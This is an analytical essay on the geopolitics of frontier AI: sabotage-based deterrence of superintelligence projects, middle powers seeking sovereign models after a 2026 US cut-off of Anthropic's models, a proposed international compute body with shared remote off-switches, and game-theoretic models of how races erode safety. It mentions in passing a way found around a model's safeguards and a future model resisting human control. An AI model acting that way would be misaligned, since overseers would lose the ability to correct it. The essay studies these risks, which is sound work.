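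RAND researchers recommend making attacks less worthwhile by building dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, whereas the MAIM proposal calls for keeping data centres vulnerable. The choice depends partly on whether one fears a war between nuclear powers more than an uncontrolled superintelligence. Fear of war is a good reason to harden data centres, but someone more worried about superintelligence may want every project to remain easy to stop. Hardening is also dangerous while it is under way, because a rival that expects to lose its ability to stop a project has a reason to attack before the work is finished.

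### Does MAIM give a reason to build?

The threat requires spies, cyber forces and, for the most extreme escalation, missiles, but not a frontier model. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, since it cannot compete in any other way. Some proposals would extend MAIM to many more states. If the threat works, states also have little to gain from racing to superintelligence, because rivals will disable the project before it succeeds.

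A better argument for staying near the frontier is that a rival that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked it could then prevent the attack, as Mazarr points out. The rival might therefore rush through the period when it was vulnerable and take less care. A country that had fallen far behind might also fail to recognise what its rival was building, and its cyber forces might no longer get past defences run by much better AI. It would have nothing to fall back on if sabotage caused only a delay. These reasons apply most strongly to a state that plans to rely on cyberattacks.

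A government that sabotages its rival's project while racing ahead with its own gives the rival no assurance that stopping would make it safer. Delaney expects the United States would escalate if China did this. He thinks that if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably also accept limits on its own AI in exchange for an American slowdown. Washington, for its part, would have to give up "global dominance" as the stated aim of its AI policy before Beijing had much reason to believe the United States would slow down.

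## Should a smaller power build its own?

For a smaller power, the case for building its own frontier AI starts with the fear of losing access to another country's. Few countries other than the United States and China have to ask what happens if a rival reaches superintelligence a few months before they do. Britain, France, Japan, India and most EU members already rely on foreign frontier AI, usually an ally's. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a place that has no frontier developer, but whose market, regional influence or rules still affect how developers deploy their models.

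### What would it protect against?

That fear came true in June 2026. Anthropic had offered Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, wherever they lived. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered the company's own foreign employees, and the company could comply only by switching off Mythos 5 and the more limited Fable 5 for every customer, including Americans. Officials gave no details in writing, but Anthropic understood that they had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

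Within a week, G7 leaders meeting in Évian were discussing a "trusted partners" scheme to bypass the block, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* (2026). The US government lifted the restrictions less than three weeks after imposing them. Fortune (2026) reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that officials had been working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests.

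A national model would have been of limited help, because Anthropic's other models stayed available and foreign customers lost only the difference between the best model and the next best. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Winter-Levy, Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Teddy Tawil (2026), calls the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives the "frontier premium". A country's own model protects it only if that model is better than any other model the country can still get.

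A national model could do more against deliberate coercion. Suppose losing all foreign AI would do a country 100 units of harm, and its own model could prevent 70 of them. A foreign government threatening a cut-off could then extract concessions worth at most 30, instead of 100. Making the threat less useful in this way is a modest form of deterrence by denial. But the June order does not look like an attempt to coerce foreigners, since American officials acted on a security worry and cut off Americans too. A European model would have reduced the harm without making the order less likely, so it would have been more like insurance than a deterrent.

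The clearest benefit of a national model against a hostile state is in network defence, where losing access to a good model could leave security holes open. A national model does much less to deter invasion. Britain, France and India have nuclear weapons for that purpose, and a Japanese model would not replace the American promise to defend Japan.

Full independence also carries costs that Clancy and Naugle (2026) call "enormous" in *AI Sovereignty*. They list the points at which an adversary can weaken a national programme, including its chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers. A European laboratory that trains its own model on Nvidia chips still depends on America for hardware, but it is in a better position than if it rented an American model. The chips it owns keep working after the supplier stops selling, whereas access to a rented model can be cut off at once. *Sovereign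 AI* (2025) accordingly treats sovereignty as a matter of degree.

### How large are the programmes?

The EU's main plan is to add computing power. In July 2026 the European Commission offered €10 billion to firms that would build seven "AI gigafactories", and said it hoped to attract another €20 billion of private money (McNeil 2026, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*). Each gigafactory would have at least 100,000 advanced chips and be about four times as powerful as the AI data centres now running in the EU. In September, 19 EU countries launched a separate industrial AI project worth more than €10 billion (Krempl 2026, *Europe's billion-euro offensive*).

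The European Future AI Initiative is the closest project to a shared frontier laboratory. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the European Commission on 2 December, according to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). The states provide computing time, and private partners have committed €800 million over five years to the laboratory, which will be non-profit (Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026)). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027.

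National plans vary widely. Britain opened its Isambard-AI supercomputer in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips. India approved a national AI mission in 2024 with a budget of about $1.25 billion. In October 2025, Nvidia announced it would supply more than 260,000 chips to South Korea's government and companies.

American companies spend far more. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. All the money for the seven gigafactories, including private money that has not arrived, comes to about $34 billion, or one month of that spending. The European laboratory's first billion euros would cover about a day. The companies' total includes warehouses and ordinary cloud services, but excluding them would not close the gap.

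Europe's models are also behind. France's Mistral has not kept pace with OpenAI or Chinese rivals such as DeepSeek, McNeil writes. The best Chinese open-weight models were about three months behind the frontier in early December, so Mistral is probably further behind. The EU's envoy for industrial AI thinks Europe has 12 to 18 months to catch up, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). The joint laboratory is due to open four to seven months into that period.

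Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that no middle power can match the United States or China on its own. Staying some months behind may be affordable, since China's Zhipu does so on a fraction of what American companies spend. But European taxpayers could reasonably ask why they should pay for a model of that kind when they can download Zhipu's.

A smaller power has some decent reasons not to rely entirely on other countries' models. Its defence ministry may not trust a model that a Chinese company trained, and training its own models keeps engineers in the country who understand how they work. Chinese companies could also stop publishing their weights, and models already downloaded would keep running but soon be out of date. Li (2026), in *AI's new gatekeepers*, describes the governments in both Washington and Beijing tightening control over frontier models. So a smaller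 power has good reason to own chips, employ people who can run and modify other people's models, and perhaps keep a model of its own in reserve. Trying to compete at the frontier is much harder to justify, even before considering how another competitor might make the race less safe.

### The multi-sovereign proposal

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy (MSADS), an essay published online in 2026, would give smaller powers a much larger role. It proposes that states move most frontier computing power into a few guarded sites under a new body, the International Organization Controlling Compute Resources (IOCCR). The IOCCR would develop advanced AI there, and members would use it for approved purposes. France would own a share of this common project instead of its own AI. The proposal is modeled on the European Coal and Steel Community of the 1950s, whose executive could decide quickly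 but answered to member governments and a parliament.

Several parties would be able to stop a dangerous project:

- The IOCCR would control the chips and models. It could deny a misbehaving member the best models, then all advanced models, and finally computing power in general.
- A minority of members, perhaps 30 percent, could together trigger remote off-switches on computing sites.
- Any state with the means could, in extreme cases, attack a site on its own. The sites would be far from cities, as under MAIM.

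MAIM is mainly about great powers threatening one another's projects. MSADS gives every member a share in the threat, adds a common laboratory, and calls for monitoring how states use AI as well as how they train it. To bring the agreement about, France, Britain and other willing states would announce deliberately vague thresholds, such as AI doing much of the work of AI research outside a common framework. They would warn that crossing one could lead to trade restrictions, then cyberattacks and sabotage, and as a last resort conventional missile strikes on data centres. The warning would apply to allies, including the United States. France would meanwhile make its nuclear forces harder to destroy, perhaps by basing missiles on land, so that the United States would hesitate to retaliate.

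A French president seems unlikely to order such a strike, because France would be attacking an ally over something the ally might do later. The author points out that Ukraine has hit targets inside Russia without provoking a nuclear response, but Russia had already invaded Ukraine. MAIM depends on governments fearing for their survival, as Delaney notes, and a French government may not see American AI as that kind of threat. The author expects this to change as AGI approaches, but guesses that France probably won't act until AI is automating a substantial part of AI research. That would leave little time to escalate gradually before research is fully automated, a point MIRI already considers too late.

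The author is also unsure whether the strategy would do more good than harm. The author is least confident in the plan to change public opinion in other countries, which voters there could resent as foreign interference. A coalition that gained a large lead might also lose interest in sharing it. If nobody adopts the strategy in time, the author's tentative second choice is an American-led project among democracies that would pause when AI can automate AI research.

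### Do more armed parties make a standoff steadier?

More parties make it harder for anyone to build superintelligence unopposed, but they also make a mistaken attack more likely. An example with invented numbers shows how much it matters whether states act alone. Suppose each state, judging independently, has a 50 percent chance of detecting and stopping a real bid for dominance and a 5 percent chance of wrongly acting against a harmless project.

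| Who can act | Chance of stopping a real bid | Chance of stopping a harmless project | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two states | 75.0% | 9.8% | 65 |
| Any one of ten states | 99.9% | 40.1% | 60 |
| Any three of ten states together | 94.5% | 1.2% | 93 |

The last column matters most for deterrence, which depends on holding back being much safer than making a bid. With ten states instead of two, a real bid is almost certain to fail, but a harmless project has a 40 percent chance of being attacked, so a state gains slightly less by holding back. Requiring three states to agree prevents most mistaken attacks and still catches most real bids.

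On these numbers, the shared off-switch is better than the right to attack alone. MSADS includes both, keeping the unilateral option in case someone captures the IOCCR. Only a few members would have missiles that could reach a distant data centre, but each of them brings back some of the risk that the voting rule removes.

The voting rule would also work less well in practice than in the table. Allies share intelligence, so three governments could easily make the same mistake together, and a hostile bloc with 30 percent of the votes could shut down a project merely because it envied it. Covert sabotage also becomes more dangerous, because in a group of ten, the victim of an unexplained fault has nine suspects instead of one. Mazarr's alternative of restraint, assurance and resilience requires less of smaller powers, because they can make their own networks and power grids harder to damage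 without anyone's permission.

### Other kinds of leverage

The Netherlands may have more influence over frontier AI than any European laboratory, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan makes most of those chips, South Korea supplies much of the memory used with them, and Japan supplies essential chemicals and equipment. Winter-Levy and the other Carnegie authors think this kind of leverage is valuable in almost every future, and most of all if AI advances quickly and cheap alternatives fall far behind. In that case, the United States would have the motive and the ability to keep the best systems for itself.

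Withholding machines is a slow punishment because chip factories can keep using the ones they have, although they need ASML's parts and engineers to maintain them. The threat therefore suits a dispute about permanent exclusion better than one about a three-week cut-off. Washington can also retaliate, because ASML's machines contain American components and the Netherlands relies on the United States for its defence. So far the Dutch government has used this power mainly against China, under American pressure.

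Most countries have no comparable chokepoint, and creating one takes a long time. Taiwan's position goes back to investments in the early 1980s. *Locked in*, a November 2026 report by the British think tank IPPR, says Britain is unlikely to control such a chokepoint alone and advises it to manage its dependence on American models together with other middle powers. Britain's technical expertise has not guaranteed it access to those models. The UK AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but IPPR reports that the US government has asked laboratories to withhold new models from the institute.

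Countries that buy AI together could demand better prices and terms, such as notice before a supplier withdraws a model. But no contract with Anthropic would have overridden the June order, so the buyers would also need an agreement with the US government.

Forethought, a research group, argues that middle powers should bargain with the United States by offering help against China. It thinks American companies will probably build superintelligence first, but that the outcome is uncertain enough for Washington to need that help. The writer Anton Leicht makes a related case for Europe, which has industrial data and expertise but lacks frontier models. Caffarra (2026), in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, replies that tying European industry to American laboratories would only deepen Europe's dependence. Her worry is strongest if AI advances as fast as Forethought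 expects, because once a superintelligence could do the partners' work, they would have little left to bargain with. They would need binding guarantees before then.

Smaller powers can also press the two superpowers to slow down together. In September, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, called for pacing frontier models, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). Some writers go further and want middle powers to form a coalition that would deter anyone, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence. None of this requires a frontier model, but it does require the coalition's members to stay united. Washington could divide them by offering access to American models to one member at a time, perhaps through the "trusted partners" idea. A government hoping to become a trusted partner would be reluctant to join a campaign against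 American AI companies.

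## How does a race change how much safety developers choose?

A country that starts its own frontier programme adds a competitor to the race, and competitors may skimp on safety to win. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives the standard formal account of this risk. Its model is simple enough to work through by hand. Later models also treat competition as a threat to safety, but differ from it in how they treat information, laggards and the question of whose mistakes matter.

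### The basic model

Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c, which reflects its skill and resources, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner then uses its AI, which works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s.

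A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team does not care who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities, and that the leader's capability exceeds the runner-up's by L. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing slightly less than s − L. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − L, so overtaking is worth about that much. If the runner-up stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the runner-up. It therefore has no reason to overtake when

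s(1 − e) ≥ s − L

This simplifies to s ≤ L/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can afford without losing first place, so it chooses

s = L/e, or s = 1 if L/e is more than 1

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, with a sentence of explanation in place of the derivation.

If e is 0.5 and L is 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20 percent chance of disaster. If the leader chose 0.9, the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.5. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.5 to the runner-up, compared with 0.45 for staying behind, so it would overtake. The leader would then have to lower its own safety level to get back in front. At 0.8, overtaking and staying behind are both worth 0.4 to the runner-up, so the leader doesn't need to go any lower.

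A lead of 0.4 is large, because the leader could choose a safety level of 0.4 and still tie with a runner-up that took no precautions. The table gives the chance of disaster for smaller leads and other levels of enmity.

| Lead | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 60% |

### What a new entrant does to the risk

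Suppose the leader has a capability of 1.0, the runner-up has 0.6 and enmity is 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, and the risk of disaster is 20 percent. A third government then builds its own AI because it trusts neither of them, and reaches a capability of 0.9. The lead shrinks from 0.4 to 0.1, the leader cuts its safety to 0.2, and the risk rises to 80 percent, even though the newcomer does not win. If the newcomer had reached only 0.5, the risk would have stayed at 20 percent, because the runner-up would still have been the leader's closest rival.

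An entrant that takes first place can lower the risk, but only if it leads by more than the old leader did. At a capability of 1.3, it would be 0.3 ahead of the old leader and the risk would be 40 percent, up from 20 percent. At 1.5, it could choose complete safety. If the race is already close, a smaller lead is enough to lower the risk. With the first two teams at 1.0 and 0.9, the risk is 80 percent, and an entrant at 1.3 would halve it.

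Caring more about safety than its rivals do makes little difference to how much safety an entrant can choose, because if it chooses more than L/e, a rival will overtake it. To make the race safer, it has to be much better at building AI than everyone else, which is hard for a country that starts months behind.

Armstrong and colleagues give all the teams the same enmity but mention that it could vary between them. If it does, the leader's safety depends on the enmity of whoever might overtake it. Suppose the entrant at 0.9 is an ally whose enmity towards the leader is 0.1. It would not want to overtake even if the leader chose complete safety. The hostile team at 0.6 would still limit how much safety the leader chose, and the risk would stay at 20 percent. On this reasoning, an American company has less reason to cut corners because of a British laboratory than because of an equally capable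 Chinese one.

### What enmity measures

The word suggests hatred, but e is really a comparison between losing the race and suffering a disaster:

e = (value of winning − value of losing) / (value of winning − value of disaster)

A government that values winning at 1, losing at 0 and human extinction at −9 has an enmity of 0.1. Even if it badly wants to win, it can choose complete safety with a lead of only 0.1 over a rival with the same enmity. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, make the cost of disaster a separate variable, which can exceed the whole benefit of winning. But officials may not weigh disaster so heavily. Rendall and colleagues warn that some might accept a 10 percent or greater chance of losing control of AI because they could not bear to fall behind a rival. Such officials have a high enmity in the model.

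A government can therefore make the race safer by making its own victory less frightening to its rival. In the earlier example of a close race, the lead was 0.1, enmity was 0.5 and the risk was 80 percent. If both sides promise in advance that the winner will give the loser a benefit worth 0.2, winning is worth 0.8 and losing 0.7, so enmity falls to 0.1/0.8, or 0.125. The leader can then raise its safety from 0.2 to 0.8, which cuts the risk to 20 percent. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the model to study a related promise, in which developers commit to giving away much of any enormous profits they make. The runner-up has to believe the promise, however, and a winner with a decisive strategic advantage could break it.

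Conversely, an increase in enmity can raise the risk even if nobody's technology changes. If a government announces that it is building AI for "global dominance" and its rival's enmity rises from 0.5 to 1, the risk with a lead of 0.4 goes from 20 to 60 percent.

### Is it safer not to know?

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know less. They draw each team's capability at random between zero and a maximum, μ. If μ is high, skill matters much more than corner-cutting. In the first case, n teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. Each then has a 1/n chance of winning. If a team cuts its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises in proportion to 1/μ, and each such gain is worth se. It also runs a slightly higher risk whenever it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses

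s = μ/(en), capped at 1

In the second case, each team knows only its own capability, x, and chooses

s = x/(e(n − 1) + 1), capped at 1

Strong teams are more careful in this second case, because they will probably win without cutting back on safety. The table applies the formulas with μ set to 2.

| Enmity | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
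|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Total ignorance is always safest, since no team can learn that cutting corners would be worthwhile in its position. The danger comes from close races when teams know everything (public knowledge), and from weak winners when they know only their own capabilities (private knowledge). A weak team can win only if all the others are weak too. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge if corner-cutting matters a great deal and enmity is modest. With two teams and μ and e both at 0.5, the risk is 67 percent with public knowledge and 78 percent with private knowledge.

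Adding teams increases the danger whenever capabilities are public or completely unknown. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the danger if skill matters enough, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team taking risks. With μ at 4 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent. This benefit is small, and I don't expect a frontier race to meet the special conditions it requires.

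In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought total ignorance was close to the real situation, because AI researchers knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Total ignorance describes 2026 poorly, because anyone can now look up how many days one company's model trails another's.

The original model also leaves no room for luck, since the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let the weaker side win sometimes. If the scores of two states differ by d, the one in front wins with probability

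1 / (1 + exp(−md))

where exp is the exponential function and m measures how decisive the race is. With a difference of 0.1, the state in front wins 52 percent of the time if m is 1, 73 percent if m is 10 and 99 percent if m is 50. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches L/e, as in the older model, and the laggard's approaches 1 − e times that.

Luck makes corner-cutting less attractive, because a slightly higher score only slightly improves the chance of winning. Publishing capabilities is dangerous mainly when luck matters little and small advantages decide the race. When states learn each other's capabilities, some find that they are far apart and compete less, while others find that they are close and cut their precautions drastically. In simulations with high enmity, public knowledge was safer than private knowledge until m reached about 6, where a 0.1 lead in score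 gives a 65 percent chance of winning.

Emery-Xu and colleagues see this pattern in the history of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work, and the United States put far more money into building one than into checking its dangers. But the war had also grown much worse by then, so it is hard to separate the effects of certainty and fear.

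Secrecy may make a single reckless choice less tempting, but it also makes an agreement harder to keep when developers can respond to each other over time. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that keep adjusting their speed, each seeing the other's progress only after a delay. The longer the delay, the larger the lead a firm can build by secretly breaking a mutual slowdown. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) describes firms that would stop if their rivals stopped. When they cannot monitor each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that the other will quit first.

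### When safer technology invites more risk

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a dangerous technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or use a weaker version it understands better. A state that learns enough can use the technology safely, but its rival may win before then.

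Making the most powerful version safer can increase the total danger. In one example with low enmity, both states use the most powerful version they can build if each attempt has less than about a 17 percent chance of causing a disaster. Between 17 and 20 percent, the laggard prefers to wait. Above 20 percent, the leader waits too, and if the laggard catches up, both use the weaker version. Safety research that cut the risk from 21 to 16 percent would therefore lead both states to use the most powerful version they can build. In a simpler, made-up example, two states use a version with a 5 percent risk because the powerful one has a 25 percent risk. If research cuts the 25 percent to 15, they may switch to the powerful version and face three times the risk they faced before.

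Once both states are using the most powerful version anyway, every safety improvement helps, so this is not a general argument against safety research. Bitter rivals are more likely to be in that position, so safety research is less likely to backfire between them than between states with tolerable relations.

Stafford and colleagues also disagree with the older model about large leads. A laggard with almost no chance may give up, and a state that has caught up can compete using a version it understands. The danger comes from a hostile laggard that is still capable, because gambling on an immature technology may be its only chance of winning. In Armstrong's model, the runner-up cannot win this way because the team with the highest score always wins.

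A formal argument for matching is that a frustrated laggard may take fewer risks if it catches up. This applies only when enmity is high and the laggard's weaker technology has a reasonable chance of success. A state that was too far behind to compete may become more reckless as it closes the gap. Stafford and colleagues warn outsiders against simply concluding that they should help one side. Reducing hostility is more likely to help, because lower enmity never increased the risk in their model. They assume that the states settle on the least dangerous pattern of behaviour available to them, which real governments may fail to do.

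### Does safety always cost speed?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, reach a bleaker conclusion than Armstrong and colleagues. They measure a country's security as

own capability − ψ × rival's capability

where ψ is a positive number that represents rivalry. If alignment slows the growth of capability, each country does best by choosing as little alignment as it can get away with. Even the most hostile teams in the older model do better than this, since a lead of 0.4 still allows a safety level of 0.4.

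The formula gives a bleak result mostly because it omits the harm a country would suffer in a disaster. Without that harm, the country would choose the minimum alignment even if ψ were zero. ψ has no effect on the choice, because a country cannot change its rival's capability by being careless at home. Catalini and colleagues argue that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger while misalignment is a prospective one. That may fairly describe how some officials think, but it assumes the neglect of safety instead of explaining it.

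Their conclusion also depends on alignment slowing a developer down. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they argue that verification, or checking that an AI system has done what people wanted, could become a company's most defensible advantage, because customers will pay for results they can trust, especially if the seller is liable for mistakes. Stafford and colleagues likewise accept that the most competitive weapon design may sometimes also reduce shared risks.

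Customer demand for safety could lower the risk considerably, as a small change to Armstrong's model shows. Suppose the first 0.3 of safety doesn't slow developers down, because customers would refuse a product without it. In the close race with a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can now choose a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0.2, since the runner-up gains no speed by going below 0.3. The risk falls from 80 to 60 percent. However, the precautions customers pay for may not be the ones that prevent a catastrophe. A bank wants an AI that gets its accounts right but has much less reason to pay for research on whether a future model will resist human control.

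### More than one prize, and more than one source of danger

AI developers compete for income during the race as well as for a final prize. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models teams that earn money from intermediate products in each round and share the market in proportion to their speed. A careful team then has some income even if it loses the race, but a faster team earns more in each round. If several developers can also prosper after the race, losing is less bad, which means lower enmity in Armstrong's model.

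The assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster is more worrying, because it may make the race look safer than it is. Either side could cause a disaster by testing dangerous systems before anyone wins. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the risk too, everyone becomes less careful. If two states are as hostile as the model allows, know nothing about their capabilities, and have precautions that count equally, each chooses half as much safety as it would if only the winner's counted, unless it would have chosen complete safety in that case. Each chooses less because half the benefit of its precautions now goes to a rival whose victory it considers no better than a disaster.

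Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, applies the same idea to companies. Each lab divides its computing power among capabilities research, safety research and serving customers, and every lab's research adds to a danger they all share. In the main example, three labs race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. This takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that served the labs' joint interests would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the risk to 4.1 percent.

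Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that the labs would choose that speed, so these figures are not findings. The comparisons within the model are more useful. Making every racing lab use 25 percent of its computing power for safety, instead of 5 percent, lowers the risk only to 53.6 percent, because safety knowledge takes time to build up. If one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow down too, but by less.

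*Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives another reason why time matters. Developers can use AI systems to help with safety research, but if they replace each generation twice as quickly, each one has half as long to help. The winner of a fast race may therefore be unable to reach the level of safety that a slower race would have made possible, even if it uses its entire lead to work on safety.

In Gan's model, if every lab published its discoveries immediately, all of them would slow to the pace set by the common rule. Armstrong's formula implies the opposite, since the winner takes no precautions when it has no lead. The results differ because Armstrong's teams can still pull ahead by cutting corners, while Gan's labs would immediately share anything they gained by going faster. Real open releases come late and leave a lot out, so they remove only some of the pressure to go faster.

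In the more recent *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also find that adding competitors reduces safety. When a fixed pool of resources is divided among more firms, some of it moves from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Entry by a cautious public developer can help in some circumstances, which gives some support to a state laboratory if the state is willing to be cautious when a rival is close behind.

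### How people race in an experiment

All these models assume that developers weigh risks and rewards correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put people in pairs and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

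The researchers found no significant difference in how safely people played when the maximum risk was 60 percent and when it was 90 percent, although they had predicted that people facing the higher risk would play more safely. A player's general appetite for risk did not predict unsafe choices either. In a further exploratory analysis of the data from 338 participants, the most reliable predictor was the opponent's previous choice. People tended to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had chosen it.

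The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were ahead tended to take fewer risks, but this effect was significant in only one of the two fullest statistical analyses, the one that also accounted for each player's first move. Participants also risked only their own winnings. If a setback had hurt their opponent too, they might have been more careful, or they might have relied on their opponent to be careful, as the models with shared danger predict.

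## Are rivals trapped in the race?

The players in that experiment tended to answer an unsafe choice with one of their own. Governments could fall into the same pattern for two reasons. Racing might be each country's best choice whatever its rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story in which two suspects each do better by betraying the other, although both would be better off if neither did. Or each country might prefer to hold back but race because it expects its rival to race. This is a trust problem, also known as a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but each will go after a rabbit instead if he thinks the other will leave.

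A prisoner's dilemma and a trust problem call for different agreements. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides want to cheat, so an agreement has to penalize cheating enough to outweigh the gain. In a trust problem, neither side wants to cheat as long as it believes the other is complying, so an agreement mainly has to let each side check that the other is.

### One race at three levels of danger

An example with invented numbers shows how the risk of catastrophe can turn one situation into the other. Winning the race is worth 10 to a country, losing is worth −10, a catastrophe is worth −100 and mutual restraint is worth 0. A country that races alone wins unless there is a catastrophe. If both countries race, they are equally likely to win.

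Suppose that one racer brings a 5 percent chance of catastrophe and two bring 10 percent. A country that races alone can expect

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5

A country that holds back while its rival races can expect

0.95 × (−10) − 0.05 × 100 = −14.5

If both race, the equal chances of gaining 10 and losing 10 cancel out, which leaves only the catastrophe:

0.90 × 0 − 0.10 × 100 = −10

The table repeats the calculation for two higher levels of danger.

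| Chance of catastrophe with one racer / two racers | Both hold back | Only this country races | Only the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% / 10% | 0 | 4.5 | −14.5 | −10 |
| 15% / 20% | 0 | −6.5 | −23.5 | −20 |
| 15% / 30% | 0 | −6.5 | −23.5 | −30 |

At 5 and 10 percent, a country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 4.5 instead of 0 if the rival holds back, and −10 instead of −14.5 if the rival races. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which both race and end up at −10, although both could have had 0 by holding back.

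If the risk is 15 percent with one country racing and 20 percent with both, a country whose rival holds back prefers to hold back too, since racing alone would give it −6.5. But if the rival races, joining in is slightly better than staying out, at −20 compared with −23.5. This is a trust problem, because each country's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If the risk with both racing is 30 percent instead, holding back is better even when the rival races.

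With these payoffs, racing alone stops being worthwhile once its risk of catastrophe exceeds about 9 percent (10 divided by 110). *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an online essay whose author teaches philosophy, makes a similar calculation for other stakes. The dilemma becomes a trust problem at a 10 percent risk if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and at a 1 percent risk if it is 99 times as bad.

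This calculation leaves out the value of losing, because a country that breaks a mutual restraint is not about to lose. Fear of domination by a rival is central to the case for building, but it therefore cannot by itself create a prisoner's dilemma. It does make trust harder. At 15 and 20 percent, if losing is worth −10, a country should hold back when it is more than 35 percent sure that its rival will. If losing is worth −50, it has to be 77 percent sure.

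One optimistic government can also start a race that the other side does not want. Suppose one government believes the risks are 5 and 10 percent, while its rival believes they are 15 and 20 percent. The optimistic government will race whatever its rival does. Seeing this, the rival will race too, although it expects a payoff of −20.

### What the RAND model adds

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give a more general version in a report for RAND. Two countries choose at the same time between developing AI at a normal pace and accelerating with less attention to risk. Exactly one of them builds AGI whatever they choose. The first country gets A and the other gets a smaller benefit, B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still wins with probability x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both pay a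 cost c, which stands for misuse, loss of control and war. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.2. Accelerating against a slower rival raises a country's chance of coming first from 50 to 80 percent, and coming first is worth 8 more than coming second. The gain is 0.3 × 8, or 2.4. If c is 2, a country is always better off accelerating. If c is 3, it prefers to keep to the normal pace as long as its rival does.

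The title is therefore more pessimistic than the result, since the model produces a prisoner's dilemma only when the advantage of coming first is large enough. But holding back is never the best choice in the model against a rival that accelerates, because one accelerating country already brings the full cost c and a second adds no danger. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the result could change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one, as in the last row of the table above.

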